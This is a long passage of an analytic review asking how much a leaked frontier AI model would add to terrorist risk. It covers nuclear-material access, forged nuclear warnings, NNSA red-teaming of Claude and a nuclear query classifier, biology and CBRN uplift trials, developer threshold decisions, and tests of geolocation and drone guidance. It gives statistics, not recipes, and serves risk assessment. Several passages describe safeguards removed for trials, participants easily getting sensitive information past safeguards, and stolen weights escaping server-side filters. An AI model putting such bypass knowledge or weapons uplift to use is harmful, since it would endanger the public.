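Difficulty in obtaining uranium or plutonium can cancel everything the group gains from the AI model. If the chance of obtaining the material is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, the group's overall chance of success falls back to about 1 in 12 million. However much the model helps with the other hurdles, the overall chance cannot exceed the chance of obtaining the material. This is the best argument that a leaked model will not lead to a terrorist bomb, and it depends much more on how well governments guard their uranium and plutonium than on what information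 the model contains.

A leaked AI model could not multiply the risk as much in Bunn's calculation, because he already gives the group a 40 per cent chance of making a working weapon. If the AI model raised that chance to 60 per cent, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to about 41 per cent. If it made success at this stage certain, the risk would be about 60 per cent. A leaked model would therefore add much more danger if terrorists are as capable as Bunn assumes than if they are as incapable as Mueller believes, because Mueller's estimate would stay tiny even after a larger proportional increase. Bunn also calculates that better security at nuclear sites could cut his original estimate from 29 to 14 per cent.

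A model could also affect how often groups try. Bunn expects groups to act when they think they have a chance, and Mueller expects most to give up when they see the hurdles. An AI adviser that made the project look feasible might lead more groups to start, whether or not it improved their real chances. If each of Bunn's two groups tried twice as often, the ten-year risk would be about 50 per cent. An accurate adviser might instead discourage groups from trying.

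Finally, if a group consults the same adviser at every stage, its chances of clearing the different hurdles are linked. Good advice would help at many stages, so multiplying the separate odds of clearing each hurdle would understate the group's chance of success. A confident mistake could also spread through the whole project, and a group without its own experts would struggle to notice it.

### Attacks on nuclear sites and shipments

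A group that attacks a reactor, a nuclear store or a shipment needs ordinary weapons rather than the industry to build a bomb. It still lacks information, but about its target rather than about physics. Bunn points out that terrorists would be quite uncertain about a site's defences, and that measures against disloyal staff are especially hard to observe from outside. A model could sort through published material and help with planning, but it can't reveal what nobody has published and may fill the gaps with guesses.

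For a group trying to steal nuclear weapons or material, guards and detection matter more than advice. As of 2006, Bunn knew of no confirmed attack by outside terrorists that was clearly meant to steal either. Terrorists attacked an American weapons base in West Germany in 1977, but its commander at the time did not believe they had come to steal. In another case, armed attackers took complete control of a nuclear facility that was still under construction, apparently without intending to steal anything. Bunn found the small number of attempts puzzling, since security at some sites was poor. One of his explanations is that an open assault would bring such a large government response that the attackers could not keep what they took.

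Thieves without links to terrorists have stolen nuclear material. By 2005, the International Atomic Energy Agency had documented 18 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium that the states involved had confirmed. None of the known cases seems to have come close to a sale to a real buyer. Buyer and seller each have to worry that the other is a fraud, a killer or a police officer, and an AI model does little to solve that problem. However, the police mostly catch careless smugglers, so selling the material may be easier than the known cases suggest.

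An attack meant to release radioactivity doesn't require building a nuclear weapon, but it might not kill many people. Mueller notes that an area contaminated by fallout or a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, could take two to ten years to become safe by peacetime standards. But those standards are extremely strict. The US Environmental Protection Agency treats an area as contaminated if staying there for 40 years would add a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer. On this view, the main damage would be fear, evacuation and cost. This view is fair for a small dispersal, but it would be rash to apply it to a large release from a reactor.

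For this kind of attack, a leaked model would be useful mainly for planning. It would be just as useful for planning an attack on an undefended crowd, which takes far less courage and skill.

### Warning systems and forged information

A group that tries to interfere with a government's warning or command systems faces no obstacle equivalent to obtaining fissile material. Jason Fritz argued in *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control* (2009), written for an international commission on disarmament, that terrorists might find it easier to provoke a nuclear exchange between states than to build or buy a weapon. James Johnson extended the idea to AI in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). He described how a third party could use forged information or cyberattacks to draw two nuclear-armed states into a conflict neither wanted.

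Hoaxes made without AI have already provoked responses from Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. American officials checked with the real minister, who denied having called. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a convicted militant calling from his prison cell. In 2016, a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel publicly that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

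Both forgeries were crude, and AI can now supply a convincing voice or video as well. But public tools already do this, so a leaked model would add little. An unreleased frontier model is more likely to help with the other half of the problem, breaking into computers.

The systems that matter most are usually said to be isolated from the internet, which stops an outsider from simply connecting but doesn't rid the software of flaws. An official quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) said that Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within hours during an authorised test, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account, saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified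 systems". Neither account mentions nuclear command, and a terrorist group would not have the access that the agencies gave their testers.

Human checks are the other defence. In November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the warning against their radars and satellites, which showed no attack, and dismissed it within minutes. A forger would have to fool several independent sources at once, and keep them fooled for long enough. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also promised in some form that people will make the final decision, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents a test of how AI models answer questions on nuclear policy.

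Such promises protect against a machine that launches weapons by mistake, but less against forgery, which works by deceiving the person in charge. The 2008 caller got a military response without interfering with a warning system. A phone call to the right minister exposed him, but a faster crisis might leave less time for one. Firing a nuclear weapon is a far bigger step than putting aircraft on alert, and no known hoax has come close to causing it. The probability that one will is low, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. Of the three nuclear dangers, though, this is the one where an AI model could remove the largest share of the obstacles.

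### Testing a model on secret knowledge

Outsiders can't easily check how accurately a frontier model answers questions about nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. The Nth Country physicists needed security clearances for this reason, and the US Department of Energy still keeps most of their reports blacked out. A company that seriously tested its model on nuclear weapons would also need cleared experts to write the questions and mark the answers, and it couldn't publish the questions or the answers.

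Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. In April 2024 NNSA experts began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to draw dangerous information out of it, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Public accounts describe the arrangement but not how much dangerous information the models contained.

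After a year of this testing, the agency and the company began to build a filter, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, in a form it could lawfully share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones. To protect its users' privacy, the company tested the classifier on invented prompts instead of real conversations. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency checked the labels.

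Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the filter caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and classified 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were weapons queries, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts if the total was a little over 300. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time.

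Even a low false alarm rate matters because real conversations about weapons development are rare. If 1 nuclear conversation in 10,000 were worrying, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. When Anthropic ran the filter on part of Claude's traffic, it saw false alarms after news from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic evaluated its own filter, and testers who use deliberately alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than a patient plotter.

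Like the company's other filters, this one runs on the company's servers, so it would not restrict the use of a stolen copy of the weights. In that case, the information the model can provide matters more, and the NNSA's experts are better placed to judge that than anyone at the company.

Their cooperation became politically difficult in 2026. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The order did not end all government testing, since American intelligence agencies were working with Anthropic on the Mythos tests reported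 in June.

The NNSA has approved its first cloud computing environment for secret nuclear data. This might make it easier to test large commercial models against classified knowledge, although FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* links the system to a government science programme, not to safety tests. The article quotes the agency's head, Brandon Williams, as saying that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with industry.

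## Trials that compare people with and without AI help

Researchers use uplift trials, which compare people with and without AI help, because a model can contain a lot of information about weapons without being much help to someone who wants to make one. Most of these trials concern biology, and most assess only written plans or answers.

### How a trial works

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work, as one researcher wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He and the non-profit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025, in what was the largest trial of its kind in a physical laboratory when the results were published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman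 and colleagues, 2026) reports those results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment tends to even out differences in motivation and ability between the groups. If people had chosen for themselves, the most motivated or able might have picked AI, which would have made the models seem more helpful than they were.

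Researchers use the internet-only group, called the control group, to estimate what people could have done without the model. Keeping AI away from this group took some effort, because search engines now put AI answers above their results. The researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' computers and on the network. Four of the 76 still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

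All participants had the same five tasks, which together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence and involved a harmless virus. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three central tasks as their main measure of success, so that they couldn't pick whichever comparison looked most interesting afterwards. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

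The people who scored the samples did not know whose they were, because two couriers had collected them and mixed both groups' samples together under code names. The participants did know whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried.

### What happened in the laboratory

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the science or told them which materials to use. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent).

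The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the control group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about 6 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent standard. It met that standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison is less trustworthy because attendance, unlike access to AI, was not random.

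The AI group also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. If AI helps novices get further before they get stuck, more of them might have succeeded with more time.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. The analysis gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at least a little. The researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. It is still the best available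 estimate of how much models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work, and it fits a modest benefit better than no effect or a dramatic one.

### What a small trial can detect

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were so much lower that the main result is based on only nine people who completed the tasks.

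With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the control group's rate, to pass the researchers' chosen statistical test. Ten successes, twice the control group's number, would not have been enough.

A model that doubles people's chances of success can still produce 13 successes by luck, so the trial could have missed the effect. Hong and colleagues put the trial's chance of detecting an effect at about 36 per cent if AI doubled the odds of success, and 73 per cent if it tripled them. At such low success rates, doubling the odds is nearly the same as doubling the rate, so the trial would probably have missed a doubling and could easily have missed something larger. News reports that AI gave "no significant uplift" are correct, but they do not mean that the uplift was zero.

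The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how often people succeed without AI. The standard formula that Hong and colleagues used in planning gives the following sample sizes for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that success rate.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 90 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 350 |
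| 1% | 2% | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 26,000 |

A trial with 350 people in each group would be expensive but possible. The last two rows are probably closer to the real problem, because few would-be attackers come close to having a working weapon. No laboratory could take in as many novices as those rows require.

Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which ten people attempted a common laboratory procedure, five of them with OpenAI's o1 model. With groups that small, if two of the five people without AI succeeded, the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level even if all five people with AI succeeded. The pilot's results favoured the AI group but were inconclusive, and it was more useful for observing how people worked with the model.

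Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot the company ran with eight people in 2024. The pilot found no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. When nearly everyone succeeds, the AI group has little room to do better, which is the opposite of the problem in Hong's trial.

### Plans and answers on paper

Plans are quicker to test than laboratory work. Graders can also score them on a scale, so a trial can detect differences that a count of successes would hide. However, a good score shows only that experts judged the plan to be good.

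RAND and OpenAI published the first well-known studies of this kind in January 2024. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested models from the summer of 2023. According to Walsh (2024), 15 groups of three people played attackers and planned a biological attack. All the groups had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Experts rated the plans about equally viable with or without the chatbot. RAND concluded that such models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh thought this might overstate the results, since the study had looked only at plans. Fifteen groups were also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

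OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, according to its summary, quoted in *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. None of the differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it measured, since a study that measures many outcomes will find a few differences by chance.

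Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have improved so much. Anthropic later gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some used its Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed, while others had only the internet. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude had far fewer critical failures. The average score was 2.53 times that of the internet-only group with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios are rough, because each condition had only eight to ten people. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although the finding was bad news for the company. It released Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

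*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found the largest effect. In the trial, 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

This trial was less strict than Hong's. Ten of the novices alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and a few found some of the questions online. Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time". These weaknesses make the exact size of the difference uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

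The models often scored better alone than novices did with their help. On one virology test, novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A model's own test score can therefore overstate how much it would help a novice. The same model could also help people more once they learn to use it better.

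### A trial that included nuclear and radiological plots

Few trials cover anything other than biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers at Amazon and a firm called Nemesys Insights ran the trial with 527 participants. It is especially relevant to leaks because they tested an unnamed pre-release model.

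Some participants wrote an attack plan with the model, some wrote one with only the internet, and some wrote one without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group they came from. The researchers counted an improvement as real uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The last condition was wise because people usually improve a plan when they get a second day to work on it, and no group had a second day without the model.

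Only the radiological plans met the standard. The chemical plans improved somewhat, but not enough to meet it, and the biological and nuclear plans did not improve materially.

The nuclear participants had to plan how to steal and smuggle fissile material, but not how to build a bomb. Technical experts gave the plans written with the model an average 8 per cent chance of delivering the material. The researchers compared this with the 17 per cent of 23 known thefts and illicit transfers in which the material had not been recovered. The result weakly supports the view that access to material is the main obstacle to a nuclear explosive. The support is weak because the experts were judging plots that nobody carried out.

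In all four fields, graders rated at least 19 per cent of the model's instruction as good as an expert's. For nuclear plans the share was 26 per cent, yet people with the model's help did no better than those without it. Expert-level advice can still add little to what a determined person finds online, so a trial needs a control group.

After the trial, Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters. In a second round of tests, the model stayed below the thresholds for every kind of weapon. A thief who had copied the weights before that training would still have had the version that failed the first test.

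Amazon's trial found no material uplift in biology, while Anthropic's found a large uplift. Amazon's participants had less time to learn from the model, with six hours for a first plan compared with up to two days in Anthropic's trial. The trials also used different models and marking schemes, and Anthropic's groups were small enough for a few strong planners to affect the average. The published results are not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

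### Where the uplift disappears

The newer paper-based trials mostly found that AI helped, sometimes a great deal, while the laboratory trials found little or no benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The comparison is imperfect because the trials used different people, tasks and scoring. Still, the low end of Zhang's range for computer problems is almost the same as the high end of Hong's range for laboratory tasks, and both trials used models from about the same time.

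The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, and some of the evidence fits. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a hand movement or a healthy cell looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

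But tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group succeeded without a mentor or AI.

In the DNA assembly task, by contrast, the AI group often failed because the models told them to use the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that incorrect advice was frequent and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. An expert would have spotted many of these errors, which novices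 had no way to recognise.

This matters for the argument that lack of skill will continue to hold attackers back. Better models can't do the physical lab work, but they can correct the wrong answers that earlier models gave. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a 2026 model that recommends the right materials where a mid-2025 model got them wrong, so part of the barrier in Hong's trial may already be gone. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard.

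Novices can learn basic skills, as Hong's control group did. However, about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had the equipment and materials. The trials therefore support a weaker version of the tacit knowledge argument. Individual skills are easier to learn than the argument suggests, but most novices still cannot do several difficult tasks correctly after eight weeks.

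### People and models outside the trials

A real group would in some ways face harder conditions than the participants in Hong's trial did. The trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to hide from the police or join the steps into one continuous project. They could also submit samples for marking as often as they liked, whereas Aum Shinrikyo never worked out whether its bacteria or its sprayers were at fault.

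In other ways, a group would have an easier task than Hong's participants, who worked alone for about 156 hours, or roughly four weeks full-time. Aum spent years and tens of millions of dollars on its weapons. A group with that much time can repeat a failed step for months, divide the work and recruit someone with training.

The recent trials include few trained people. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with more than modest knowledge of the field, on the grounds that experts could already plan an attack unaided. That is reasonable for a trial about novices, but many people are neither novices nor experts in the field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Aum's Seiichi Endo, for instance, was a virologist, but the cult had him growing bacteria. Someone like him might gain more from AI than a novice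 because he could recognise a wrong answer, or less because he needs less help, and trials of novices can't show which.

Hong and colleagues used models without their usual safety filters, and Anthropic removed the safeguards for its planning trial. Almost 90 per cent of Zhang's participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But besides removing safeguards, someone with stolen weights could train the model further on specialist material or connect it to other software. Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst case or what a model could do with extra tools built around it.

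Hong's and Zhang's trials used models from 2025 or earlier. A trial takes months to run and more months to analyse, and by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, AI companies had released better models. Someone who stole an unreleased model would have an even newer one.

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not directly give the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of Hong's trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in outbreak risk is a judgement, but it makes sense because laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

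## Tests of what models can do on their own

Trials with people are slow, so developers and governments also rely heavily on tests of the model alone. Examiners give the model questions or a computer task and score what it produces. A company can run such a test in hours or days on an unreleased model, the kind a thief might copy. These tests can also cover subjects that trials have barely touched, such as steering a drone. But they show only what a model can do for a careful examiner, and a violent group may get more or less out of it.

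### Virology questions

The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, to test models on problems that come up in laboratory work, often with a picture of the experiment. Questions can have several right answers, and the model scores only if it picks all of them and no wrong ones. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent, higher than most of them.

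Newer models have pulled further ahead. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the report a developer issues with a new model) gives virology test scores of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 57 for Mythos Preview and 56 for Mythos 5. Anthropic's other chemical and biological tests showed significant gains from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, so the virology test no longer seems to distinguish between the best models.

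Other tests have had similar results. In its report on trends in frontier AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that they beat experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. Yet the novices in Hong's trial completed the core tasks no more often with such models than without them.

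### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

Developers use such results to assign models to levels, which determine the safeguards each model gets. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Aum had the money that CB-2 assumes but could not recruit the specialists, although it was trying to make known agents rather than new ones.

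OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is close to CB-1, since it covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI first applied it in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help and described the decision as a precaution.

Anthropic similarly finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passes CB-1, and treats the model as if it does for lack of compelling evidence to the contrary. So "CB-1" and "High" mean that a company could not rule the danger out, even if no one has watched a novice succeed.

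The automated tests behind the CB-1 decision gave mixed results. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Older models had scored slightly higher on the task where Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earn marks, and it did not think the model had become less capable. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5 produced workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens, while even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all 10.

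The decision on CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence for it came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. But if all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it, but no team worked without AI to test this.

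Mythos 5 also did well on harmless stand-ins for weapons research. In one, it predicted the properties of unpublished RNA sequences, and its average score was higher than that of 90 per cent of the 57 skilled people who had taken the same test. Anthropic calls this kind of result "necessary but insufficient" as a sign that a model can design dangerous biology.

Anthropic still decided that the model did not meet the CB-2 threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway, and it failed to account for how errors build up over a long project. In a planning exercise about catastrophic attacks, all five teams' plans had critical gaps. Nobody made any of the designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic can't say whether they would have worked.

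The verdict also depends on the wording of the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic earlier described CB-2 in terms of help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording is more specific and refers to substituting for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances, which seems closer to the old description than to the new one.

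Outsiders have trouble checking such a judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which examines the public evidence on a later version, notes that Anthropic depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. Few other organisations could repeat them, particularly without a copy of the model that has no safeguards.

Later models have received the same two verdicts. In summaries updated on 2 October, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as CB-1 but not CB-2. Experts found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. A company could fix these weaknesses of judgement without solving any of the material problems a weapons programme faces.

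By October, Anthropic was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, its new small and fast model, as CB-1, so that level no longer separates the most advanced models from small ones. Anthropic could not rule out CB-1 help from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AISI reports external data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier. If that gap holds for biology, which is uncertain, some models that anyone can download reached a similar level around the turn of the year. A stolen model would then add little to a novice's chances with a known weapon. It would add more for a trained team seeking help near the CB-2 level, which no open-weight model is known to provide.

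Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5 to the general public as Claude Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Filters on the company's servers block these queries, so a leaked copy of the weights would retain the model's biology capabilities without the filters.

### Finding people from what they post

A group planning an attack may need help with much more ordinary tasks than designing a pathogen. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on 10 September, covers two such tasks: locating people and writing flight software for drones. The company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, designed the tests and ran them on Anthropic's models and Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3.

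| Model | Photo location, median error | Text location, median error | Drone hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | Drone hits, all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 20.1 km | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 20.9 km | 53% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% | 1.6% |

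In the photo test, each model had to locate 6,000 pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without searching the web or seeing the location data. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km, but they can look and move around in street scenes, so the tasks are only roughly comparable. Anthropic says that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" with outdoor photos, and the figures support this for the typical photo. The Flickr pictures have been public for years, so the models could have seen them in training, but they did about as well on photos taken after their training data ended.

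A median error of 37 km is too large to find anyone. The share of photos that a model places within a kilometre is a better measure for targeting, although that distance in a city still takes in thousands of homes. The gap between the models is narrower on this measure, at 23.7 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.7 per cent for Kimi K3. Someone who stole Mythos Preview would get that close on about 7 more photos in every 100 than someone who downloaded Kimi K3 for free.

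In the text test, models read one week of 2010 Twitter posts from each of 1,697 users and estimated where the user lived. They could search the web, but a monitor rejected searches that quoted a post. Every model in the table had a median error of at most 32 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City, where many of the users were. To check whether the models had memorised the data, the team gave them only the code names of 185 users, and no model could locate them.

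At least one of the six models placed 135 of the users, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of their homes. Most of these users had named a street, a venue or a campus building. Another 17 had given clues such as dialect, local events and sports teams, and the team attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck. Some plausible approaches failed. For example, two models took a surname from one user's post about a dead grandmother and searched family records, but their guesses were about 90 km from the user's home.

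In the account-linking test, models had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person. The team had a model invent all the posts, which described protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, and made 200 tasks of varying difficulty. It scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of claimed links that are correct) with recall (the share of real links that the model found):

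F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model can't get a high F1 by linking everything to everything, because its precision would be too low. Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the people in the story took more care to hide. In a second part of the test, models had to identify who in the story was worth investigating. Their scores differed less there, and Kimi K3 did about as well as Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

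Anthropic emphasizes that Mythos Preview finished a typical assessment in about 11 minutes, while a person would need about two and a half hours just to read the roughly 37,000 words involved. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts is much of what protects people from this kind of search. That argument is persuasive, and it holds even if the model is no better than a person. But Anthropic concedes that the invented posts were repetitive and unnatural, so the scores can be used to compare the models but not to predict how they would do with real people.

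These abilities matter more for stalking, repression or assassination than for mass-casualty attacks. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible rarely needs to find a particular person, and the locations of crowded places are public. The tests also don't cover following a moving target in real time, which Anthropic leaves to future research.

### Flight software for drones

In the drone tests, each model got a written brief and a simulated small quadcopter with a camera. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote the flight software, launched the drone, reviewed the result and revised the software before the next launch. The team randomised every launch so that a solution to one exact situation would not be enough.

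In the guidance test, the drone started in the air 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle, with the target already marked in the first image. Every model made five attempts at each setting, with 12 launches per attempt. The table's rates for a parked vehicle are rough because each comes from 60 launches but only five independent attempts.

Performance fell quickly as the task became harder. When the vehicle was moving at road speed, Opus 5 hit it in 47 per cent of launches, Mythos Preview in 20 per cent and Kimi K3 in 1.6 per cent. When the vehicle's colour no longer stood out from the background, Opus 5 hit it in 8 per cent of launches and the others never did. No model could reliably handle a vehicle that was camouflaged, tried to evade the drone or had decoys around it.

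In a second test, the drone had to find a target and drop a weight on it. Even Kimi K3 landed the weight within five metres of a stationary, marked target on 83 per cent of flights. When the target moved slowly, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53 per cent of flights and Opus 5 on 76 per cent. With a weaving target and gusts of wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 per cent of flights and no other model on more than 7 per cent.

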